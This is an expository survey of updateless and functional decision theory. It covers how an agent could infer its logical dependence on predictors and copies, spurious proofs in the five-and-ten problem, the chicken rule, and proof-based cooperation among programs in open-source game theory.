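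Someone has to draw the tree, however, as in the smoking problem, here with a lesion instead of a gene. The tree looks at first like the one for Newcomb's problem, with the lesion in the predictor's place, but AlephNeil puts chance there instead, because the predictor's guess follows from the agent's source code, while the lesion is supposed to have influenced that code before the agent could choose. UDT disregards this influence, and with the tree redrawn it recommends smoking. One commenter, who otherwise praised the account, thought that reframing the problem to get the correct answer "seems like cheating". The redrawing may well be right, but AlephNeil did the reasoning that justifies it, without using the instruction to maximise over the tree.

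Nesov commented that UDT doesn't search its environment for copies of the agent. On this reading, the problem statement lists the agent's locations, and UDT would overlook another agent with identical source code unless the statement specified that the two were linked. AlephNeil asked whether UDT would take both boxes in a version of Newcomb's problem where the predictor examines a program T with the same source code as the agent's program S. AlephNeil suggested that a faculty of mathematical intuition could surely notice that two programs have the same code. Nesov answered that somebody settles such questions "manually" before UDT receives the problem.

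Wei Dai then corrected this. The letter S in the example programs stands for the agent's actual source code and isn't a special symbol meaning "a copy of the agent". The agent knows this code by quining, a technique for writing a program that can reproduce its own text. UDT1 is supposed to take account of anything logically related to it, including copies and predictions, without looking for copies as a separate step. Wei Dai acknowledged unsolved problems with how it does this.

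Nesov withdrew the earlier reading and agreed with AlephNeil. Nesov now said that only the toy examples use "explicit updateless control", in which the world program comes with the agent's decision already marked as a parameter. On this revised view, UDT itself is a slightly less formal version of ambient control, and the mathematical intuition module searches for the points from which the agent controls the world.

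The correction also affects how strongly UDT's successes on standard problems count as evidence. In the program for counterfactual mugging, the predictor receives S by name, so a human reader can see the link at once and assume the agent sees it too. The example therefore doesn't test whether any actual module could find a link that the author didn't mark.

A participant in the same discussion also pointed out a problem with quining. A program that gets its source code this way may be wrong about it, because someone could alter the rest of the program and leave the stored description unchanged. The participant concluded that the program could not check the description without an external device that reads its code back to it. People have no copy of their source code at all. Another suggestion was that an agent should consider what would happen if everything with the same experiences and memories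 made the same choice. But two agents could share all of those and still act differently if one had hidden software that made it defect. An agent that has to infer its influence on the world therefore needs an accurate description of itself as well as of the world.

### The copy hidden in the world

Nesov put the case for inferred dependence most directly in the 2011 discussion of "Agent simulates predictor", arguing against the participant who had proposed the typed form. Nesov first claimed that a decision theory shouldn't restrict the kinds of fact an agent may consider. Once someone has built an agent, it will do well or badly in every situation it could meet, including unfair and ridiculous ones. The only good reason for the agent to ignore a fact is that it doesn't care about that fact or its consequences.

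The proponent of the typed form replied that Nesov's example programs weren't really functions. They mention agent() without defining it, so they have hidden parameters, and anyone who mixes hidden parameters with visible ones can mistake them for independent. The solution is to ban undefined names. When Nesov asked how one could know that a program had none, the proponent said that any compiler can check.

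This check would catch world() if the code of agent() were missing. But in world2() and world3(), agent2() could be a copy of the agent's code with all its names changed. Every name would then be defined and the program would compile, yet the prediction would still depend on the agent's decision. Nesov also described a copy that is much harder to detect. Somebody obfuscates it, runs it on an emulated computer inside a web browser on another emulated computer, obfuscates the result, and puts it into a world program along with a planet and a few billion people. It is hard to see how anyone could make sure that such a world doesn't depend on the agent.

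The proponent answered that the rules don't allow this. The strategy is written in response to the world, so the world's author has no strategy to copy when writing it.

This is a reasonable rule for people who set problems. But Nesov had a good answer to the point about timing, which is that someone can copy an agent's code into a world program without knowing the agent's strategy. The code already exists when the agent meets the world, and only then computes the strategy. If someone later changes the world, the agent's strategy may change, and the copy's behaviour will change with it. So a world can depend on an agent's strategy even if it was written before anyone had worked that strategy out.

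Restricting worlds to something inert, such as a table that lists every response in advance, wouldn't fully solve the problem either. Nesov noted that the process that produced the table might depend on the agent. A table with the single entry "prediction: one box" looks like a constant, but if somebody filled it in by simulating the agent, the table would have been different if the agent had decided differently.

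Nesov considered the copying a side issue. Nesov's concern was that the world may depend on an agent in ways too convoluted for anyone to trace, and "we don't get to choose the real world". The proponent said they knew of no important aspect of the world that wouldn't fit the format of question, answer and procedure. Nesov asked who would do the fitting. Even if there is always a correct way to write the world as a function of the agent's policy, knowing that it exists doesn't help the agent find it. Nesov thought the proponent saw no reason for UDT because they were assuming what UDT is meant to deliver. The proponent thought they were talking past each other because they had started from different definitions, and proposed writing those definitions up before continuing.

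Nesov is right about an agent that has only a description of its world. The typed form specifies what a finished problem looks like without giving such an agent a way to produce one. Nesov's argument shows that the agent needs to infer the dependence, but doesn't settle whether it can.

### What the halting problem rules out

The theory of computation limits any search for hidden copies. The halting problem is to write a program that can read any other program and report correctly whether it will ever finish. No such program exists. Suppose there were one, called H. Someone could then write a program G that runs H on G's own text and does the opposite of what H reports, running forever if H reports that G will finish and stopping if H reports that it never will. H would therefore be wrong about G.

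The same limit applies to detecting copies. Take any program Q, and imagine a predictor that plays Newcomb's problem with the agent every day forever. On day n, the predictor runs Q for n steps. If Q has finished by then, the predictor runs a disguised copy of the agent and uses its answer as the prediction. Otherwise, it predicts one-boxing. Each prediction finishes as long as the agent's code does, and the predictor eventually runs the copy if and only if Q finishes. A detector that could tell whether any such predictor ever runs the copy would therefore solve the halting problem. Finding the copy's code inside the predictor's code wouldn't be enough, because the predictor may never run it.

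A small change to this argument shows that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it computes the agent's policy. Let a suspect program give the agent's answer on day n if Q is still running after n steps, and a different answer if Q has finished. The program matches the agent on every day only if Q never finishes, so deciding whether it matches would also decide whether Q finishes.

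These results count against strong claims on both sides. No compiler can enforce the typed form's restriction on arbitrary code by accepting exactly the worlds that have no hidden copy, and no mathematical intuition module that runs as a program can find every dependence without ever reporting a false one. The results don't affect an author who builds a world from parts, because that author knows where the copies are.

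Despite these results, an agent could still work out many dependences. *Decision Theories*, an online series that compares agents which reason about source code, observes that a well-written inference module returns either a correct answer or "Unknown", while a careless one may run forever and a bad one may return something false. A well-written module could recognise every copy that differs from the agent only in its names, and many that run inside familiar emulators. If the daily game lasted only a thousand days, checking whether the predictor ever runs the copy would take at most a thousand steps of Q. An agent that can't be certain of a link may still act on a probability.

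Simulation is a poor way to look for these links, even in a small world. If an agent runs a copy of itself to see what it will do, the copy may run another copy, and so on without end. Reasoning about the code avoids this, because one can prove that two programs return the same output without running either. Ambient decision theory takes this approach. Nesov's *Ambient Decision Theory* describes it as a variant of UDT that replaces the mathematical intuition module with first-order logic, so that an agent finds a dependence by proving it.

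## Whether the dependence can be derived by proof

Updateless decision theory relies on its mathematical intuition module to work out what the agent's decision affects, but Wei Dai didn't specify how the module does this. In 2010 Vladimir Slepnev proposed a specific method in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, building on Nesov's idea of ambient control. His agent searches for mathematical proofs of what follows from each of its possible decisions.

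### An agent that searches for proofs

As in Nesov's examples, agent() and world() are constant programs, and the agent can read the code of both. It chooses in three steps:

1. Search through every proof up to some fixed length in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers.
2. Record each proved statement of the form "if agent() = a, then world() = u".
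3. Find the recorded statement with the largest u and return its a.

In Newcomb's problem, the agent returns 1 to take one box and 2 to take both. The two conditionals in Nesov's "moral argument" are that if the agent returns 1, it gets 1,000,000, and if it returns 2, it gets 1,000. Both have short proofs that need only the code of world(), because one can follow its steps with 1 or 2 in place of each call to agent(). The agent records both statements, returns 1 and gets the million.

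The statement about returning 2 is trivially true because the agent returns 1, and it would still be true with a billion in place of 1,000. Slepnev explains that the agent still gets the figure right because it uses only statements it has proved. If it had a proof that returning 2 yields a billion, that would be the largest figure it had recorded, so it would return 2. The "if" clause would then be true, but world() would return 1,000, so Peano arithmetic would have proved something false. As long as Peano arithmetic proves only truths, no such proof exists.

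A commenter extended the argument to wrong payoffs of any size. If Peano arithmetic proved two different payoffs for returning 2, it would also prove that the agent doesn't return 2, because world() can't return two values. Any payoff for returning 2 would then be provable, including a billion, which is impossible by the original argument. So each action has only one provable payoff, provided the limit on proof length leaves room for the extra steps.

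The agent can't use this reasoning to predict itself. The reasoning assumes that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. This is fortunate, because an agent that could prove in advance that it wouldn't return 2 could also prove any payoff at all for returning 2. Another commenter listed the problem's axioms, including the rule that the agent never takes the action with the lower payoff. A reply pointed out that this rule has to stay outside the theory in which the agent searches for proofs. Otherwise the agent could work out which action it won't take, and its conclusions about that action would be worthless.

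The same discussion gives an example of why true statements aren't enough. Suppose an agent would get 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2, and it relies on a module that estimates how likely logical statements are. The module assigns 99 per cent probability to the statement "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 1" and to the statement "if the agent takes action 2, it gets 5". The agent takes action 2 and gets 5. Both statements turn out to be true, the first only because the agent didn't take action 1, so checking the module's accuracy would never reveal the fault. A reliable module to fill the gap in UDT1 therefore has to meet a stricter standard than truth, and Slepnev proposes provability.

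When a reader asked what the proof search adds to replacing each call to agent() with a constant, Slepnev answered that it doesn't add much. The proof search does handle Nesov's world2(), where the prediction comes from a differently written program, as long as the agent can prove that this program returns the same output as the agent does. Slepnev called the algorithm completely impractical. Its purpose was to show that an agent with perfect knowledge of its own code can still compare alternatives, even though only one of them is consistent with that code.

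### The five-and-ten problem

How well the method works depends on how the agent searches for proofs. Suppose it can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and its payoff is the value of the bill it takes. The correct statements about both actions have short proofs. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) explains how the agent can still end up with $5 if it stops investigating an action as soon as it has proved one payoff for it.

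The agent might first find a proof that taking the $10 yields nothing. It compares this with the $5 it can get from the other bill and takes the $5. The statement "if the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing" is then true because its "if" clause is false. Benson-Tilsen calls such statements spurious counterfactuals.

This shows how the statement could be true, but not how Peano arithmetic could prove it. Löb's theorem explains how it could. According to the theorem, Peano arithmetic can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" only for statements S that it already proves, even though the implication only means that a proof of S can be trusted.

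Take the statement "the agent takes the $5". Suppose that, when investigating the $10, the agent always checks for a proof of a payoff of zero before any other payoff, and that Peano arithmetic can establish this from the agent's code. The reasoning then goes as follows:

1. The agent will find a proof that taking the $5 yields $5.
2. Suppose it is provable that the agent takes the $5.
3. Then it is provable that the agent doesn't take the $10.
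4. Then it is provable that if the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing.
5. The agent checks for that proof first, so it records a payoff of zero for the $10.
6. It compares 5 with 0 and takes the $5.

Steps 2 to 6 show that if "the agent takes the $5" is provable, then it is true. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves the statement outright. The agent does take the $5, and nothing in the derivation is false.

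The derivation needs facts about the order of the proof search. Without them, the same argument could also show that the agent takes the $10, and Peano arithmetic would be inconsistent. Benson-Tilsen concludes that it can be dangerous for this kind of agent to know the order in which it will find proofs.

Slepnev's 2010 agent avoids the trap if its limit on proof length is high enough. It keeps searching after the first proof and acts on the largest payoff it has found. Once it has proved that taking the $10 yields $10, a spurious proof that it yields nothing doesn't change the agent's choice. If there were a spurious proof that either bill yields more than $10, the agent would take that bill, and Peano arithmetic would have proved something false. But if the limit allows the spurious proof that the $10 yields nothing and not the correct one, the agent may take the $5.

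In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (December 2011), Slepnev objected that nothing in the world program determines what the limit should be. An agent that searches without a limit needs some other rule for when to stop, and a participant in the discussion of *A simple approach to 5-and-10* noted about a similar agent that stopping at the first success brings the problem back. Proof length doesn't seem to separate spurious statements from serious ones either. One reader suggested rejecting a conditional if there is a shorter proof that its "if" clause is false. Slepnev replied that someone could make an agent with this test fail in the same way by altering the formal system so that some proofs are longer than others.

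### The chicken rule and what it costs

Nesov found a way to block the spurious proofs in 2011. Before the agent considers any payoffs, it looks for a proof that it won't take some action. If it finds one, it takes that action immediately. People who work on these agents call this "playing chicken with the universe", or the chicken rule. Slepnev's 2011 agent follows it:

1. If the formal system proves that agent() ≠ a for some action a, return a.
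2. Otherwise, for each action a, find a payoff u for which the system proves "if agent() = a, then world() = u". Give up if some action has no such u.
3. Return the action with the highest payoff.

This agent has no limit on proof length. It uses a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can determine whether any given program will finish, and so whether any given statement has a proof.

In the five-and-ten problem, suppose the system proved that taking the $10 yields nothing. It also proves that taking the $10 yields $10, so it would prove that the agent doesn't take the $10. The agent would then take the $10 by step 1, so the system would have proved something false. If the system proves only truths, no such proof exists, and the agent takes the $10 at step 3. The same reasoning shows that the agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem.

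Slepnev valued this result mainly because it gives a clear meaning to "optimal" for an agent in a deterministic world. If the formal system proves that one action is better than the others, the agent takes it, and no arbitrary number in the agent's code affects the outcome. The agent's choice is still fully determined, but the system can't prove what it will be.

Benson-Tilsen asked whether a less drastic rule would be enough. He studied agents that have a fixed list of possible payoffs for each action and use an oracle to check them in order, recording the first one they can prove. With two actions and no ties, such an agent takes the worse action when that action's true payoff and the first payoff checked for it are both higher than the first payoff checked for the better action. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that first checks 5 for the $5 bill and 0 for the $10 bill meets both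 conditions and takes the $5.

The agent can avoid this by checking the highest possible payoff first for every action. If the system could prove that the agent won't take some action, the agent would record the highest payoff for that action, then take either it or another action with the same recorded payoff. Either choice would contradict something the system had proved. This search order has the same effect as the chicken rule, and Benson-Tilsen proved that, for agents of this kind, it is the only one that guarantees the best action in every world.

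Benson-Tilsen found it unattractive that the rule makes the agent deliberately sabotage its own self-knowledge, and he didn't know whether an agent that could rewrite its code would keep the rule. The 2011 agent defines good choice but can't be run, because the oracle doesn't exist. It also gives up at step 2 when an action has no provable payoff. Slepnev thought the model accounted well enough for problems in which the relevant proofs are easy, but not for others, such as a Prisoner's Dilemma between players with different payoffs.

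It is also unclear how to extend the chicken rule to agents that assign probabilities to logical statements. For such agents, the equivalent of a spurious proof is a badly founded estimate of what would follow from an action they almost never take. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes spurious proofs and these bad estimates as forms of the same problem. It compares the chicken rule to random exploration, in which the agent takes every action with some small probability and so collects data about all of them.

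Participants in the discussion of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* noticed that exploration raises the question of dependence again. Suppose an agent facing Newcomb's problem takes both boxes, except that one time in a thousand it chooses at random. World() runs the agent twice, once for the prediction and once for the choice. If each run has its own source of randomness, then when the agent takes one box, the prediction is almost always "both boxes". One-boxing then appears to be worth about $500 and two-boxing about $1,500. If both runs use the same random draw, the opaque box is full whenever the agent takes one box, and one-boxing appears to be worth $1,000,000. To get useful data, someone has to link the randomness in all the copies of the agent, which requires knowing where the copies are.

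According to a commenter on *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic*, the five-and-ten problem arises only because people have used logical implication to stand in for "what would happen if", and the limits of that substitute shouldn't surprise anyone. The diagnosis seems right. An agent can easily get the $10 by setting its own action by hand and calculating the result, as a causal decision theorist does, but that agent would also hold the prediction fixed in Newcomb's problem. Proof search was attractive because it could find links like the one between action and prediction without being told about them, and a replacement for logical implication would have to do that too.

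### Two formalisations of updateless decision theory

Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* examines two ways of making updateless decision theory precise, one based on graphs and one on proofs. Philosophers call a counterfactual with an impossible "if" clause a "counterpossible", so the term includes logical counterfactuals.

The graph version adapts Pearl's method for causal decision theory. It adds a node for the agent's algorithm, with arrows to everything the algorithm's output determines. In a Prisoner's Dilemma against an identical program, arrows run from this node to both players' actions, so setting the node sets both actions, and the agent cooperates.

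Soares and Fallenstein found this unsatisfactory because nobody knows how to get the graph from a description of the world that doesn't mark the algorithms. Even a reliable detector of disguised copies wouldn't be enough. Suppose the opponent does the same as the agent 80 per cent of the time and the opposite otherwise. Cooperating is then worth 0.8 × 2, or 1.6, and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3, or 1.4. To calculate these values, the agent needs a graph in which the opponent's action depends partly on the agent's algorithm and partly on chance. Other algorithms may be correlated with the agent's without referring to it, and it isn't clear how changing one logical fact should affect them.

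The proof version needs no graph. It lists the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it checks whether Peano arithmetic proves that any of the actions leads to that outcome, and it returns the first action for which there is a proof. In the Prisoner's Dilemma between identical programs, neither action provably leads to a payoff of 3. Cooperating provably leads to 2, so the agent cooperates. Any proof it finds already covers the agent's copies, so the agent never has to locate them separately. Because the search begins with the best outcome, the agent also gets the benefit of the chicken rule when evaluating its own actions.

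This version also needs a halting oracle. Soares and Fallenstein accepted this because they wanted to define the best action, not write a practical program. They were more concerned that the definition isn't useful where proofs are lacking, which can happen when the world involves chance or when other agents are trying to prove what this agent will do.

Their most serious objection is that the definition can fail for agents other than the one that uses it. Suppose the actions High, Med and Low lead to outcomes worth 3, 2 and 1, and someone uses the proof version to find which action would have been best for a trivial program that always returns Low. Peano arithmetic proves that the program doesn't return Med, so it also proves that if the program returns Med, the outcome is worth 3. If the search reaches Med before High, it picks Med as the best action. The chicken rule doesn't help, because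 the program being judged doesn't respond to proofs about itself. In their longer paper, Soares and Fallenstein asked whether a rock with "Low" written on it counts as an agent, and what it would mean to say that the rock could have chosen High.

If the problem statement gives the outcome as a function of the policy, the program's policy is easy to evaluate. High yields 3 and the program's policy yields 1, so the policy is a poor one, however simple the program. The proof version doesn't support this conclusion because it includes only facts about what the program does, and any statement of the form "if the program does X, the outcome is Y" is true when the program doesn't do X.

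### Functional decision theory and its arrows

Functional decision theory also treats the agent's decision as the output of an algorithm. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, first considered an operation that would take a logical statement and update the agent's probabilities as if the statement were true. They didn't know how to define it, so they used a graph, as in the graph version of UDT. The agent chooses the action a that maximises

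E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

Here V is utility, P is the agent's probabilities, x is what the agent has observed, and G is a graph showing how changes in one variable affect others, whether the connection is causal or logical. FDT(P, G, x) is the node for the output of the agent's algorithm. The "do" operation sets that node to a and recalculates every variable that depends on it.

Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that the formula takes G as an input, and compare this to causal decision theory, which takes a causal graph as an input. Pearl has explained how to learn causal structure from observation and experiment, but no equivalent explanation exists for logical structure.

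Two of their worked examples show how the theory's recommendation depends on the graph. In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the algorithm to both the agent's action and the prediction, so the theory recommends one-boxing. In the smoking lesion problem, smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and avoiding a fatal cancer is worth $1,000,000. An arrow runs from the algorithm to the action, but none runs from the algorithm to the cancer. Smoking therefore affects only the agent's enjoyment, and the theory recommends it.

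If the smoking problem had an arrow from the algorithm to the cancer, as reliable as a predictor that is right 99 times in 100, it would have the same numbers as Newcomb's problem. Refraining would be worth $990,000 and smoking $11,000, so by the same formula the agent should not smoke. The theory reaches the answers its supporters want in both problems because it was given different arrows for each.

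They had a good reason for doing so, since a predictor works from a model of the agent's reasoning and a lesion doesn't. They compare the predictor and the agent to two calculators doing the same sum on opposite sides of the world. If the sum had a different answer, both would show it. But if two calculators happen to be the same colour, painting one doesn't change the other. This is a sensible guide for a person drawing a graph, but it isn't yet a procedure that an agent could apply to a description of the world. The success of the worked examples is no evidence that the agent could find the arrows unaided.

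Yudkowsky and Soares also considered whether an agent could avoid logical counterfactuals by imagining that it used a different decision function, rather than that its own function had a different output. In Newcomb's problem, however, the predictor has modelled the function the agent actually uses. To keep the prediction in line with the action, the agent must imagine that everyone who predicts its real function gets the other function's output. It then needs to know what would change if its real function behaved differently, which is the kind of logical counterfactual it was trying to avoid.

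They regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason about conjectures that may turn out to be false, and people are fairly good at noticing when others are predicting them. An agent needs a theory only of the logical counterfactuals about its own output, not of all logical counterfactuals. This is a fair reason to expect that workable methods exist. But *Cheating Death in Damascus* acknowledges that a full specification of the theory also needs a notion of similarity, and people's skill at noticing predictors doesn't define similarity or the counterfactuals.

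Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, argues that a decision theory can't take the probabilities linking actions to outcomes as given, because rival theories disagree about how to construct them. According to *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026), decision theorists tend to use causal diagrams as informal aids whose formal status is often unclear. The paper proposes basing them on structural equation models, in which an equation for each variable specifies how it depends on other variables and on chance. These equations make a stated dependence precise, but they don't remove the problem Topper raises, because an agent that lacks the equations still has to find them.

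The dispute over the verdicts also continues. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) calls functional decision theory an interesting alternative but defends two-boxing. It suggests focusing the debate on a simpler case, in which the lesion affects a person's decision rule instead of their desires. It argues that causal decision theory rightly recommends smoking in this case, and that functional decision theory should agree. The case is a useful test of how to draw the graph, because the lesion is now connected to the algorithm itself. When the agent varies its output, the cancer stays the same if the arrow runs from the lesion to the algorithm, but not if it runs the other way.

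### Taylor's two alternatives

Jessica Taylor has argued that the search for a theory of logical counterfactuals is misguided. Suppose a robot learns that its source code is A, and then goes left. Later it runs A and finds that A always goes left in that situation. If the robot asks what would have happened had A gone right, it is asking about a world that contradicts itself, and reasoning about that world far enough will reach the contradiction. Taylor offers two ways to understand the robot's choice that avoid this contradiction.

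One response is to deny that there is any fact about what would have happened. Before deciding, the robot doesn't know what it will do, but it can still work out what follows if it goes left and what follows if it goes right, and choose on that basis. Once it has decided and knows its code, statements about what follows from the other action become empty. Slepnev's proof-searching agents fit this view well.

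The drawback, according to Taylor, is that what is open for one agent may be settled for another that knows more or has thought for longer. This makes it hard to judge whether somebody else chose well, as with the program that always returns Low. Spurious proofs also remain a danger. Since the robot reasons from everything it has learned, it would also refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging once it knew it had lost the toss.

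Taylor's other proposal, which she came to prefer, is to let the source code vary with the policy. The same code can't produce two policies, so if the robot had gone right, its code would have been something other than A, and it would have seen different code when it looked. The world the robot imagines when it considers going right is then consistent. A proof that A goes left is no longer a problem, because it doesn't apply to a robot with different code. Taylor therefore thinks the chicken rule becomes unnecessary.

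This means giving up the assumption that what an agent has seen so far depends only on what it has already done. If the robot's code had been different, its programmers would have written something different, and something earlier would have caused them to. Taylor accepts that the original difference would be in random events, initial conditions or even the laws of physics.

Abram Demski objected that worlds like these may be poor guides to action. Suppose a robot has faced the same choice many times and has learned that going left gives a reward of 10 and going right gives 5. To evaluate going right, it has to imagine a program that would go right despite all this experience. The most likely world containing such a program might be very different from the real one, such as a world where this choice rarely comes up and going right would probably give 100. The robot would then go right expecting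 100, though in the real world it would get only 5.

Demski also described how the mistake could keep recurring. Some programs could have a built-in exception that makes them go right whenever they have done so too rarely. If some of these programs belong to worlds with unusually high rewards, the robot may copy one of them each time its share of right turns falls below some level, say one in ten. It would then never learn to go left consistently. Demski presented this as a possible outcome, not a proven one, because Taylor hadn't specified a full decision procedure.

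Taylor replied that logical counterfactuals are even stranger, because they require the robot to imagine that a program which perfectly maximises its utility goes right when left is plainly better. It is easier to imagine that the program has another goal or maximises imperfectly. Demski found the proposal more plausible after this exchange but still expected it to run into his problem.

Another participant suggested changing the code as little as possible, so that the imagined program differs from A only by going right in this one situation. This keeps the rest of the world close to the real one. In Newcomb's problem, though, someone must decide whether the predictor's model of the agent contains the same edit. One-boxing wins if it does, and two-boxing wins otherwise.

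Taylor answers that the agent's model of the world may already specify what the agent should expect to observe under each policy, and that learning a good model is a problem for every approach. She thinks updateless decision theory makes sense when a problem specifies which consequences follow from which policy, and that difficulties arise when it doesn't. Letting the code vary removes the contradiction from the alternatives the agent imagines, but the dependence still has to come from the model.

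### Machine-checked proofs about other programs

Work on proof-searching programs has made the most progress in open-source game theory, where programs play games after reading each other's source code. The main example is DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". In a Prisoner's Dilemma, it searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

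Löb's theorem, which caused the failure in the five-and-ten problem, leads DupocBot to cooperate with a copy of itself, even though each program seems to be waiting for the other. If it were provable that both programs cooperate, each would find the proof and cooperate. By Löb's theorem, it follows that their cooperation is provable. A version of the theorem for proofs of limited length shows that the two programs do cooperate once the maximum length is large enough, without needing an oracle. Programs that search for proofs can also cooperate with opponents whose code looks nothing like their own. A simpler program called CliqueBot cooperates only with opponents whose code is identical to its own, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that it therefore defects against a program that does the same thing but has different formatting.

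Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, formalized this theory in Lean 4, a programming language for computer-checked proofs. They specified the formal system that the programs use and settled the open problem of what happens when DupocBot plays CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Lean has checked every outcome they report, although some of the theorems depend on unanswered questions about how long certain proofs must be. *Math for AI safety* also describes an automated system that writes cooperation proofs for pairs of programs.

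These results show that programs can prove how other programs will respond to them, which is part of what Nesov wanted from an agent. The games make this easier in one respect, because each program receives its opponent's code as a separate input and doesn't have to find the opponent in a larger world. The games also don't address logical counterfactuals. DupocBot follows a fixed rule and looks only for proofs of what its opponent will do, whereas an agent choosing between $5 and $10 has to work out what it would get if it took the bill it will actually leave behind.

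## Which decision problems can be written as a function of the agent's policy

A problem in the typed form needs no proof search, because its author has already written the outcome as a function of the agent's policy. Such a function can't describe a world that gives different outcomes to two programs that compute the same policy.

### Prizes and penalties for source code

The easiest case to give up is a dollar prize for any agent whose source code, read as a number, is prime. Roughly one in 7,000 numbers that are 10,000 bits long is prime, so a programmer could win the dollar by adding spaces to a program of about that length until it passed a primality test, without changing its decisions.

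In the 2011 discussion, one participant saw no need to ban the case, because the agent gets the same amount whatever it does and a decision theory can correctly conclude that the choice doesn't matter. That is right for an agent that is already running, but it doesn't help someone who compares theories by what their followers earn.

Orseau and Ring make a similar point in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* about environments that contain the agent's code. For every agent, some environment always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. So no agent can do as well as all the others in every environment, even in the long run.

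Orseau and Ring kept such environments and ranked programs by their average utility over all environments, weighted by a prior. In an earlier measure they build on, each extra bit in an environment's shortest description halves its weight. An environment that punishes one complicated program must have a description long enough to identify that program, so it gets very little weight. These environments have little effect on how one should choose, whether one excludes them or averages over them.

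### Agent simulates predictor

"Agent simulates predictor", usually credited to Gary Drescher, is harder to set aside. The agent has much more computing power than the predictor, so it can simulate the predictor and learn what is in the opaque box before choosing. It then treats the contents as fixed and takes both boxes. The predictor can't simulate the agent, but it can work out in general terms that such an agent will take both boxes, so it leaves the opaque box empty and the agent gets $1,000. A simpler agent that could only take the opaque box would have got $1,000,000.

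*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* describes a formal version in which both sides search for proofs. The predictor fills the box only if it can prove that the agent will take one box. It uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and considers proofs only up to a fixed length. The agent uses Peano arithmetic, which is weaker, but has no limit on length. It looks for a proof that some action yields $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0, and acts on the first proof it finds. The agent loses as follows:

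1. Peano arithmetic can reproduce the predictor's limited search, so it proves whether the box is full.
2. If the box is full, the agent proves that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000, and takes both.
3. If the box is empty, the best payoff the agent can prove is $1,000 for taking both boxes, and it takes both.
4. ZFC has short proofs of these steps, so the predictor proves that the agent will take both boxes and leaves the opaque box empty.

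The result changes if the agent and the predictor swap proof systems, so that the agent uses ZFC with a limit on proof length and the predictor uses Peano arithmetic without one. ZFC can prove that Peano arithmetic proves only truths. It can also prove that Peano arithmetic will verify whatever the agent does, because the agent's search is finite. The agent can therefore prove that the box is full if and only if it takes one box. It proves that one-boxing yields $1,000,000, takes one box and gets the money. The losing agent couldn't prove that its predictor's axioms were reliable, although it could reproduce the predictor's search.

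A commenter thought one could argue that the losing agent is right to take both boxes, since it doesn't know that the predictor's axioms are consistent, but still found it worrying that the agent proves that one-boxing yields nothing and doesn't prove that it yields $1,000,000.

The proponent of the typed form called "Agent simulates predictor" ill-posed because the predictor's mistakes depend on how the agent reaches its answer as well as on the agent's policy. For example, if two programs both take one box, a predictor that leaves the opaque box empty when it can't prove anything could still fill the box for only one of them.

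| Program | What the predictor proves | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box immediately | the agent takes one box | $1,000,000 |
| Takes one box after a calculation too long for the predictor to follow | nothing | $0 |

The policy is the same in both rows, so the outcome isn't a function of it.

Slepnev, who had posed the problem, still thought it fair in a sense, because the prediction is logically tied to the decision. A stupid agent would do well if it always took one box and badly if it always took both. He wanted a theory that could handle such problems, even if that meant counting more kinds of problems as fair.

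He seems to have become less sure later. One answer in *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a "fair" problem?* is by someone who had defined three classes of fair problem, which match Slepnev's published models: games with a single player, programs with a halting oracle, and formulas in provability logic (the logic of what a formal system can prove about its own proofs). The answerer agrees that "Agent simulates predictor" doesn't seem fair in spirit, notes that it fits none of the three classes, and reports not having managed to define a fair class for programs without oracles.

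Another answer, evidently by Wei Dai, defends the problem because it captures part of how bargaining works. Suppose a person and an agent that can fully simulate them each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets that many dollars. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The person reasons that the agent will predict whatever they write, and writes 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1, since any higher number would leave it with nothing. The person therefore gets $9 to the agent's $1, despite being the weaker reasoner.

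The questioner replied that this is to be expected when dealing with other agents, and suspected that a theory that did well on such problems would do badly on others. Wei Dai argued that if one theory is good at these problems and another is good at the rest, an agent could first work out which kind of problem it faces and then apply the right theory. That may work, but the first step also takes computation, and a weak predictor would have to be able to follow it.

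Another way to make the problem fair is to repeat it. If the predictor learns from all the earlier rounds, it will eventually predict any regular pattern of behaviour, whatever code produces it. From then on only the agent's policy matters, but in the early rounds its code can matter too.

### A chance to rewrite the program

The proponent of the typed form also proposed that a problem is well posed exactly when it would not change if the agent could rewrite itself after reading the problem and before the world program started. The proponent thought no other problem was fair, solvable in principle or interesting.

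The test needs careful reading. Newcomb's problem is well posed in the typed form, even though some agents would do much better in it if they could rewrite themselves. A causal agent that could rewrite itself before the prediction would become a one-boxer and gain $999,000. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) presents a forerunner of functional decision theory that also treats the agent as a computation whose results may show up elsewhere. He argues that in a large class of problems, causal and evidential agents would choose to imitate a timeless agent if they could.

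The test makes more sense if it compares the best policy the agent could choose with the best code it could write. In the typed form these give the same result, because the code affects the world only through the policy. The table applies this version of the test to an agent that starts each problem in a bad position. In the last problem, an agent gets $100 if it has never used a certain decision theory, but this agent has used it.

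| Problem | Result without rewriting | Best result with rewriting | Function of the policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, with the best policy | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | yes |
| Prize for prime source code | $0 | $1 | no |
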